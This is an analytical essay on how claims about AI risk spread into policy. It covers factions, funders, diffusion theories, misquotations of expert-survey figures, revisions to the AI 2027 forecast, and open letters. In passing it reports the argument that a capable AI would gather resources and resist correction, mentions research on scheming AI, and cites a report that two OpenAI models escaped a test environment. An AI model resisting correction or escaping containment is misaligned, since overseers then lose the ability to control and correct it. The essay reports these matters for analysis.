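# How AI-Risk Claims Travel from Researchers to Legislators, and How Money and Industry Shape the Debate

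## The actors, the claims and the theories used to explain their spread

An AI-risk claim is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause serious harm, from job loss to human extinction. In the early 2000s, such claims circulated on a few mailing lists and blogs. By the mid-2020s, legislators were holding hearings on them, writing them into bills and fighting elections over them. Social scientists have several theories about how such ideas reach government, most of them older than the technology. The reasons a claim spread don't settle whether it is true, since a rich donor may have paid to publicize a sound warning, and competent people may have spread a mistaken one because they sincerely believed it.

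### Three kinds of claim

Some claims are forecasts of what AI systems will do, by some date or with some probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, forecasts that a "misaligned" superintelligence, one whose goals differ from ours, would wipe out humanity. Many researchers give a personal estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that people on all sides criticise that term as subjective and unscientific. Unlike a dated forecast, which anyone can score when the date arrives, a probability for an event that happens once or never can't be scored, so listeners tend to judge it by who is giving it.

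A policy proposal is a call for somebody to act, so it is neither true nor false. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. President Biden's executive order later that year contained a compute threshold, a legal trigger set at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations of training. When an unusual number or definition appears in a bill, a historian can try to trace it to an earlier document.

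Expectations about work and professions concern which jobs AI will replace or change, and how fast. They resemble forecasts, but they often come from consultancies and executives, and people act on them directly. A firm that stops hiring junior staff because its managers expect automation helps produce the outcome they expected. Whether an expectation comes true is therefore a poor test of whether it was well founded.

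A single document often combines a warning about AI risk with a policy proposal. A reader of the 2023 pause letter could accept its warning but reject the pause, or support the pause for different reasons.

### Who makes and carries the claims

Researchers in universities, non-profits and companies produce most of the original claims about catastrophe. The companies that build AI systems also warn about them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all endorsed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The largest funder on the safety side is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* puts its funding for work on risks from advanced AI at more than $530 million since 2016. Think tanks turn research into memos and testimony, consultancies sell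 forecasts and advice to firms and governments, and journalists decide which warnings get a wide audience. Legislative staff have more influence than their titles suggest because they read the memos, prepare the questions for hearings and often draft the legislation.

Some people fill several of these roles. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, married a co-founder of Anthropic and joined that company in January 2025. Marc Andreessen argues against regulating AI, and his venture capital firm invests in it. Justen discloses that his employer, a centre for AI journalism, takes money from Coefficient Giving. These ties don't prove bad faith, but they make it harder to count independent voices, because five organisations repeating a claim may share one funder or one source.

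### The main camps

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, sort the debate into three groups and read one manifesto from each.

Those who stress catastrophic risk generally argue that AI companies are deliberately training systems to pursue goals, and that nobody has a reliable way to make those goals match human ones. They think a system far more capable than people would tend to gather resources and resist correction whatever its goal, so a failure might be permanent. Justen traces this camp from a 1990s mailing list of technology enthusiasts, the Extropians, through the web forum LessWrong to effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to where its members calculate they will do the most good. People in the camp disagree about remedies. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development. Many people around Coefficient Giving see Anthropic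 as a cautious developer worth having at the frontier, while those closer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, see it as another company building dangerous systems. In 2023 the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the camp their support. As the coalition grew, its agenda widened to include job loss and concentrated power.

The first argument of those who want faster development is economic growth. Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto Oldenburg and Papyshev use, argues that technology is the only lasting source of rising living standards and that every delay means fewer cures and more deaths. This camp also suspects that safety rules will protect large incumbents from small companies and open-source developers, and give governments new powers over citizens. Its online form, "effective accelerationism", appeared in late 2022. According to Justen, the "Tech Right" around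 President Trump then adopted much of its outlook and added rivalry with China as another argument for speed.

The third camp stresses harms that are already happening, such as biased policing and hiring tools, surveillance and underpaid data work. Its members attribute these harms to existing inequality, which AI systems reproduce and enlarge, and they want affected communities to have a say, including the right to refuse a system altogether. The text representing this camp is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after Google dismissed her. Oldenburg and Papyshev say the camp favours regulation but also tends to think reform is futile. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the first is better supported, since by their own account this line of thought informed the European Union's AI Act.

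Three manifestos are a small sample, and manifestos are more extreme than the people who sympathise with them. Bristow and colleagues go further and call the familiar split between "ethics" and "alignment" (the effort to make AI systems do what people want) a caricature. They do find that the main source of disagreement is how likely uncontrollable AI is. Many of the other disagreements follow from it, including what is urgent, where money should go and who is acting in good faith. The two groups also resent each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises the critics' "distraction argument" as the claim that a focus on improbable catastrophes takes funding, talent and attention from harms that fall on marginalised people now. Alignment researchers answer that their critics dismiss the danger without arguing against it. Yet both groups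 distrust the companies' voluntary promises and support many of the same rules.

A forum post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, points out that on almost every important issue two of the camps line up against the third. Catastrophists and accelerationists agree that AI is advancing very fast, while accelerationists and critics of present harms agree that extinction is the wrong thing to worry about. Some important people fit none of the three camps. The populist right around Steve Bannon distrusts technology companies over jobs, children and religion. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists" who see the technology as one more way for corporate elites to gather power. Individuals can also hold conflicting positions. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) observes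 that many of the big players want to believe both that AI must slow down and that America must win a race. By September 2026 the American broadcaster NPR was offering its audience a guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026).

### Theories of how claims spread

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of expert influence in a special issue of the journal *International Organization* (Haas 1992). He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, criteria for valid knowledge, and a policy project. Officials facing uncertainty ask these experts to interpret the situation, and the experts' view becomes durable when they take up posts in agencies and advisory bodies. Haas expected the effect to be largest where officials regulate something for the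 first time and have no strong prior views. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that whichever network reached officials early would set the terms of debate. It also predicts that the network's influence would weaken once the parties take sides, since a study of the postwar economic settlement in the same issue found that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) was an early attempt to apply this to AI researchers. Belfield took five conditions for persuasiveness from *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), a review in which Cross complained that most research had kept to scientists and single cases. Experts are more persuasive when the issue is uncertain and prominent; when they have access to decision-makers; when they have respected data and goals that suit existing institutions; when they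 act early or in a technical phase; and when they are more credible and united than their rivals. Belfield judged that all five conditions broadly held, and expected the window of influence to shrink, though not close, as the subject became political. However, he defined the "AI community" too broadly, combining researchers, engineers, campaigners and some other technology workers. The camps do not share the beliefs about causes that Haas's definition requires. It is safer to speak, as Bristow and colleagues do, of an epistemic community concerned with existential risk, and to treat other networks separately.

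John Kingdon's multiple streams framework, from 1984, gives luck a larger role. Problems, proposals and politics run as separate streams, and policy changes when a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time or money in getting a proposal adopted, joins them during a brief "window". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that solutions may have to exist before attention arrives, because attention tends to move on before anybody can work out options, and that most windows close unused. If the framework applies to AI, groups with drafts ready before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 should have done well afterwards, and hearings should far outnumber laws. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews later work that separates getting onto the agenda from getting adopted, and reports one argument that large technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs" active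 in every stream at once. He also reports the criticism that the framework's flexibility makes it hard to apply and to use for comparing cases, and he leaves open whether it yields testable hypotheses or only descriptions. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) add that Kingdon left it unclear who the agents in each stream are.

The advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier developed from the late 1980s, describes coalitions of officials, researchers, journalists and lobbyists who share basic policy beliefs and coordinate for a decade or more. They learn from evidence about details, but seldom change their core beliefs without a shock from outside. This suggests that the AI camps will be stable and alliances between them fragile. The American "AI-sceptic" movement is a good test case. A communications director quoted in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes "two big buckets"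 of concern within it, acute harms and existential threats. In July 2025 politicians from Bernie Sanders to Josh Hawley opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate rejected it 99–1, but it is easier for a coalition to stop a bill than to agree on one.

Framing theory is about how issues are presented. According to the communication scholar Robert Entman, a frame selects some aspects of a situation and thereby suggests what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what to do. Framing AI risk as extinction suggests that a national-security agency should handle it, while framing it as job loss suggests a labour committee. The same claim should therefore fare differently depending on its frame. Signé cites 2024 research by Schiff with a similar finding, that public attention on social media moved the congressional agenda when it concerned AI's economic side but not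 when it concerned ethics. The framing of a single word can also change. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's own texts, traces "safety" from the name of a technical test environment in 2019 to a term for risk and governance in 2023–2024, when its use rose five-fold. The analysis also shows that word counts can mislead. Mentions of "policy" surged in 2017–2018, but the word then mostly meant the rule by which a program chooses its next action.

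Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for visions of desirable futures that groups share, institutions stabilise and people act out in public. On this view, governments would adopt a vision of the future along with any particular rule. Bareis and Katzenbach, cited by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compared Chinese, American, French and German strategy documents and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. This evidence shows only that the documents are similar in this respect. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route.

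The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about a technology's future change what happens. A promise attracts money, the money creates obligations to deliver, and backing out becomes difficult. Bareis and Katzenbach describe such a "lock-in" in the national strategies. The theory predicts that alarming claims can work like promises, because both give investors reason to think the technology will be powerful. According to Justen's history, for example, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel gave them their first major investment within weeks.

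The last theory is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit, since a few firms with much at stake organise more easily than millions of voters with little. The benefits they seek include subsidies and barriers against new competitors. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that leading companies will favour licences and costly tests that small rivals cannot afford, and resist rules that would constrain their own business. Bristow and colleagues list ways in which talk of extinction can serve companies: it makes their products sound powerful, gives executives a dominant voice on regulation and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. But these benefits are only weak evidence of why companies talk about extinction. Their support for a rule is also weak evidence of capture, and who bears the costs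 under the final text is a better guide. Companies can also capture regulators by controlling the technical information that officials rely on.

### Access, influence and three tests

Suppose a foundation pays the salary of an adviser in a senator's office, and the senator later introduces a bill that the foundation likes. The salary proves that the foundation had access, but not that it influenced the senator. Measuring influence would require knowing what the senator would have done without the adviser, which nobody can observe. The senator may have taken on the adviser because of an existing interest in AI, or the news that spring might have led to the bill anyway. Influence can also be underestimated, because an adviser who quietly talks a senator out of a clause leaves no bill to count. The same problems apply to a company lobbyist whose diary lists forty meetings.

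Haas advised researchers studying expert influence to identify the network's members, establish what they believed and trace what they did. The next step was to look for credible outcomes that the members' activity prevented, and for other explanations of the decision. Three tests make this advice more rigorous.

Timing is the simplest test of influence. A policymaker's position should change after the contact. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the US Defense Department, and in June Google announced that it would not renew. Belfield counts this among the successes of AI activism, and the order and closeness of the events support him. Order alone misleads when two events have a common cause. ChatGPT preceded both the open letters and the hearings of 2023, so the fact that a hearing followed a letter is weak evidence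 that the letter caused it. The test is most useful for ruling influence out, because an adviser can't have created a view the senator already held.

Variation between similar cases is stronger. Haas called for comparing countries and organisations where an expert community was active with those where it was not, and for looking at the periods before and after. Combining the two gives a simple estimate:

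influence ≈ (after − before, where the community was active) − (after − before, where it was not)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both places, such as a famous product launch. It works only if the two places would otherwise have changed in parallel. Advocates and lobbyists undermine this assumption by going to the states and committees that already look promising.

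Random assignment deals with that problem. If a researcher randomly chooses which legislators receive a message, the groups differ on average only in the message, so any difference in their average behaviour is its effect. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff did this with emails about AI to American state legislators. The method suits narrow questions, such as how a message affects whether legislators open an email. No one can randomly assign a billionaire donor or a frontier AI company to a country, so evidence about effects of that size has to come from the timing of events and comparisons between cases.

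## How researchers produce forecasts and risk estimates

Legislators tend to hear AI-risk claims as estimates, such as a 10% chance of extinction or a 2027 arrival date for superhuman AI. Researchers attached conditions to both estimates when they produced them, but many of those conditions had been dropped by the time the estimates became famous.

### The AI safety community and its four sites

Shazeda Ahmed studies how ideas about AI spread through institutions. In 2024 she published an account of the AI safety field in the journal *First Monday* with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, former colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now) have merged into one epistemic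 community. Haas kept that term for experts whom officials consult, but Ahmed and her colleagues require only shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine how members keep the community going.

Their study is descriptive and covers four sites: web forums together with career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They use an imagined undergraduate to show how the sites connect. She joins a student group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and chooses her career because of what she reads there. Later she builds language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Recruitment and research reinforce each other because they happen in the same places. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is five years away is a research result that also gives a student choosing a career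 a reason to join the field now. Once she joins, she writes for readers who mostly arrived by the same route and share her premises.

Prize competitions also produce forecasts and risk estimates. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest paid $225,000 for six essays on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The funder invited dissent because it wanted arguments that might change its views, but it also set the questions. In 2026 the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, ran a competition aimed at government. It received five forecasts and 29 policy submissions, written for an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

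The study makes a good case that such a loop exists. Its strength is unclear because the researchers deliberately left out comparable communities, including the AI ethics researchers who criticise this one. Every academic field attracts students with its own questions and then publishes what they find, so without a comparison it is hard to say whether AI safety does this to an unusual degree. In UCLA DataX's later *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of influential people in AI come from the safety field. She says a non-expert may mistake their views for the consensus of the whole discipline.

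### The dispute over insularity

People inside the field have made a similar complaint. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One of the most common answers to a question about the movement's mistakes was that it was "too insular." The experts were also divided on the standard story of takeover by a misaligned system. Seven accepted it to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it.

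Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from late 2025, set out the case against this insularity at length. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism also came from close to the field. The article also covers the defence of publishing on forums and as preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review). Until quite recently, according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and federal agencies had little interest in funding it. Forums and preprints let people work on the problem for most of a decade when few departments would have hired them to do so. Preprints are also faster. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and by then a new model may have replaced the one it describes. Machine learning as a whole has moved to preprints for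 the same reason.

The drawbacks of this isolation are easiest to see where outsiders already had relevant knowledge. Researchers in natural-language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's inner workings, keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with the established venues. Another group compares research on "scheming" AI with the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, when committed researchers read too much into their animals' behavior. Access is also a problem, because researchers can join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, only by winning the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. When Krueger asked non-academic safety researchers why they avoided academic venues, one common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked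 with them.

The argument from neglect is weaker than it was, because applications to MATS, a training programme for the field, have grown about twenty-fold in three years and university students now want to work on safety. The argument from speed has grown stronger, since models change faster every year, but it only justifies publishing early. It isn't a reason for critics from other fields not to read the work afterwards. In 2026 the dispute turned towards politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a technical community had warned of the risks before it built a broad coalition. A reader replying to the earlier article in Transformer said the field compared poorly with climate science, which had at least made its research understandable to the public.

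### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

The best-known number in the debate comes from surveys of machine-learning researchers, most of whom don't belong to the AI safety community. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace, ran the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The surveyors have ties to the safety field, but they invite everyone they can reach who has recently published at certain leading conferences, or a random half of them.

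For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Grace and her colleagues contacted about 4,271 authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 738 replies (17%), some of them partial. For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%. About 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

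"Extremely bad" could cover many things, so the surveyors asked smaller, randomly chosen groups about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They repeated these questions in 2023 with a much larger sample. They wrote to authors from six venues at 18,459 working addresses and offered $50 for a reply, and 2,778 people, or 15%, responded (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

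| Question | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559; 5%; 14% | 2,704; 5%; 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149; 5%; 15.7% | 1,321; 5%; 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162; 10%; 20.5% | 661; 10%; 19.4% |
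| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 655; 5%; 14.4% |

Respondents gave the third row a higher probability than the second, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy us and so can't be more probable. In 2022 this might have been chance, because different people answered each question and the groups were small. In 2023 the gap between the means was 3.2 points, about 2.7 times its standard error, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. AI Impacts had suggested another explanation in 2022, that a specific, vivid story often seems more likely than the general category containing it.

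Question wording changed the dates even more. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of fully automating every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude after they saw example odds for other rare events. They warn that answers this sensitive to how a question is asked are not an accurate guide to the truth.

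A common objection is that worried researchers are more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the method, Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and that people who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a strong defence of the median but a weaker one of the share of people who said 10% or more, because respondents who had thought harder about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers, and that share could depend more on who replied.

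### How 48% of one sample became "half of AI researchers"

AI Impacts lists ten notable works that cite the 2022 survey, five of them from the *New York Times*. One is a March 2023 essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who compared the situation to boarding an aeroplane after half its engineers had put the chance of a crash at 10%. They wrote that half of more than 700 surveyed researchers gave a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The essay kept the survey's wording about disempowerment but gave the wrong number of respondents for it. Roughly 700 people replied to the survey as a whole, but only 149 answered one of the questions with that wording and 162 answered the other. The essay's "half" matches either the median answer of 10% among the 162, or the 48% of the 559 respondents to the broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

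As others repeated the claim, they shortened it to "half of AI researchers think there is a 10% chance of extinction". This version replaced "respondents" with "researchers", although 48% of 559 respondents is about 268 people, some 6% of those contacted. The views of most of the other 94% are unknown. The short version also left out the assumption that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the 5% median and the quarter of respondents who answered zero. Grace concedes in the *FAQ* that shortening the result to "extinction" can mislead, since some respondents seem to have had other disasters in mind.

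The 2023 survey should have changed the slogan, because the share giving at least 10% fell to 38% on the question that had produced 48%. On the three narrower questions it ranged from 41% to 51%. The press instead turned to the median, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of January 2024 headlines reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. IFLScience reported the 5% as a mean, which understated the result, since the actual means were about 16% and 14%. It also repeated an error by Grace and colleagues, who wrote that up to 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than" 10% chance, although their own chart counts answers of "10% or higher". The difference matters because people like to give round numbers such as 10%.

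Academic writers have been no more reliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years but omits the median and the disempowerment clause, and its sources for the passage include Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) misreports a 10% chance of human-level AI by a certain date as 10% of experts naming that date. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal whose case alarming figures would strengthen, quotes the 38% correctly, including "at least", "respondents" and the condition about superhuman AI. An accurate short version of the 2023 result is that, depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something comparably bad.

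### Newer surveys

Later surveys suggest that the choice of whom to ask matters as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question to people before a Harvard talk on existential risk. Their mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% for the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. The audience had chosen to attend, and two years of rapid AI progress separated the surveys, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is right. It does show how easily an organiser could obtain a frightening number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the original question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models were trained on human writing, which by then included a good deal about the AI Impacts survey, so their answer is hardly independent evidence.

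Finding suitable experts is also difficult. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree* found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Safety specialists know the arguments, but many entered the field because they found them convincing. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same people repeatedly to compare their forecasts with events. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the panel's median member in 2025 expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

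*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the survey most likely to produce the next slogan. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, a method in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. They judged that, if business went on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But "catastrophic" here included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which one large hurricane can cause. Anyone who puts this figure next to the AI Impacts ones without the definition will be comparing outcomes that include such a loss with the end of humanity.

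### AI 2027 and its changing dates

Scenarios present forecasts as stories, which are easier to remember than medians. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superhuman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert comments. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. After finishing a version that ends badly, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team had found no good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

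The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. It was earlier than their medians, the years by which they thought there was a 50% chance the event would have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2029. Alexander disclosed in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still the mode and because changing it "would be annoying". The scenario's website had no prominent note about this until November 2025. By then, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) had listed *AI 2027* in a table of expert predictions with only the year 2027.

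The authors counted almost a million visitors to the site within weeks, and they gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, Vice President JD Vance reportedly said that he had read the paper. His remark is evidence that the paper reached the highest level of government, but little evidence that it influenced him. Three months earlier, Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the administration kept pressing for lighter regulation through the rest of 2025.

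The movement's forums scrutinised the forecast more closely than most newspapers did. A pseudonymous critic examined the code behind the dates, and the forecasters conceded that a graph they had publicised did not represent their model's typical output. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December by the organisation behind the scenario, forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August shortened the team's forecasts slightly more.

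The largest revision came on 10 November. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From those figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, a system that a company would give up its entire human research staff to have.

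The change that looked like a retreat got the most newspaper attention. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Independent* and others followed. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that journalists had exaggerated the delay by comparing the old mode with a new median, and had attributed Lifland's model settings to Kokotajlo. The team admitted that it had not displayed the comparable numbers prominently. The smaller revisions of April and August appeared in the project's newsletter, which was far less conspicuous than the website that had made 2027 famous.

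The November change spread quickly, at least among people who follow the subject. Eight days later, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to it, including many sceptics', in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Within two days of the change, the large Chinese portal 凤凰网 had covered it in *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind: a super AI researcher may arrive next year"). The article kept the condition about a slowdown and included METR's range for the acceleration, from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. It also noted that the 80% was a subjective guess and that the public version of METR's report omits some of the supporting evidence.

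## How open letters, resignations and news coverage carry the warnings

Few legislators read forecasting newsletters. They usually meet AI-risk claims in the news, where warnings compete with other stories for space. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) starts from a 1972 finding that the news media influence which issues people think about more than what they conclude. It also cites Swedish research in which the public came to see heavily covered issues as more important over time. Coverage is therefore part of agenda-setting, the process by which an issue gets policymakers' attention, although whether public attention moves Congress is a separate question.

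### From a warning to a headline

A reporter on a daily deadline can't check whether a superintelligent system would escape control, so she looks at who is making the claim. A famous scientist is credible enough, and so is an unknown employee of the company concerned, who has seen things outsiders haven't. Geoffrey Hinton had both fame and inside experience when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk.

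The warning also needs a phrase short enough for a headline. When the safety researcher Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, Fortune (2025) put his description of the race between labs as a "very risky gamble" at the top of its story. Adler's reason was that no lab knew how to align the systems they were racing to build, and that racing made it less likely that anyone would find out in time. That reason takes longer to explain, and readers who see only the headline miss it.

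Bruinsma and colleagues cite work by Xian and others showing that English-language coverage of generative AI spikes around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. During a spike, editors want people to comment on the event, and a researcher with a warning can be one of them.

Once an official repeats a warning, political reporters who ignored the original have a story to cover. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, more than three months after its release. The warning then had her backing as well as that of some researchers and company executives.

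Groups with money can pay online creators to spread their message instead of waiting for news coverage. ControlAI, a British safety non-profit, talks openly about doing this. All the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Its sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The industry side also pays for promotion, with less disclosure. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by a watchdog group, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to AI companies, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention a sponsor, and the investigators had to infer most of the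 payments.

### Three public statements and what officials did next

The best-known collective warnings differ in how much they ask for, and this affected who was willing to sign.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Wording | A letter of several paragraphs. Labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; if they won't, governments should impose a moratorium | One sentence of 22 words. Reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | One sentence. Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support |
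| Prominent signatories | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry |
| Officials' next steps | Members of the European Parliament called for a summit; no government imposed a pause | Britain's prime minister responded within days and hosted a summit that November | No government adopted a prohibition |

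The heads of the leading labs signed only the extinction statement, the only one that contained no specific demands of them. A pause would have delayed their next products, and the prohibition proposed in the 2025 statement would have ended what several of them describe as their companies' purpose. Populists, clergy, former national-security officials and celebrities supported the 2025 statement instead. They disagree about almost everything else, so they would have struggled to agree on a longer text.

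Officials responded most visibly to the extinction statement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that his government was "looking very carefully" at it, and a week later he announced a summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. But Sunak had already met the heads of the same three labs on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and the official account of that meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The statement therefore can't have introduced him to the idea of existential risk, though it may well have made a summit easier to justify to others.

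The best evidence that the pause letter reached legislators is an open letter written in April 2023 by a group of European legislators working on the AI Act. They cited the pause letter, distanced themselves from its more alarmist passages and asked for a summit of world leaders. The Act was proposed in 2021, so the pause letter could at most have influenced amendments. After the 2025 statement, American policy moved in the opposite direction, and that December President Trump signed an order intended to override state AI laws.

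Later organisers seem to have noticed the trade-off. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Senior people at the labs could sign because the letter asked for tools that might be used later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the letter followed news that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed testing environment.

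### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

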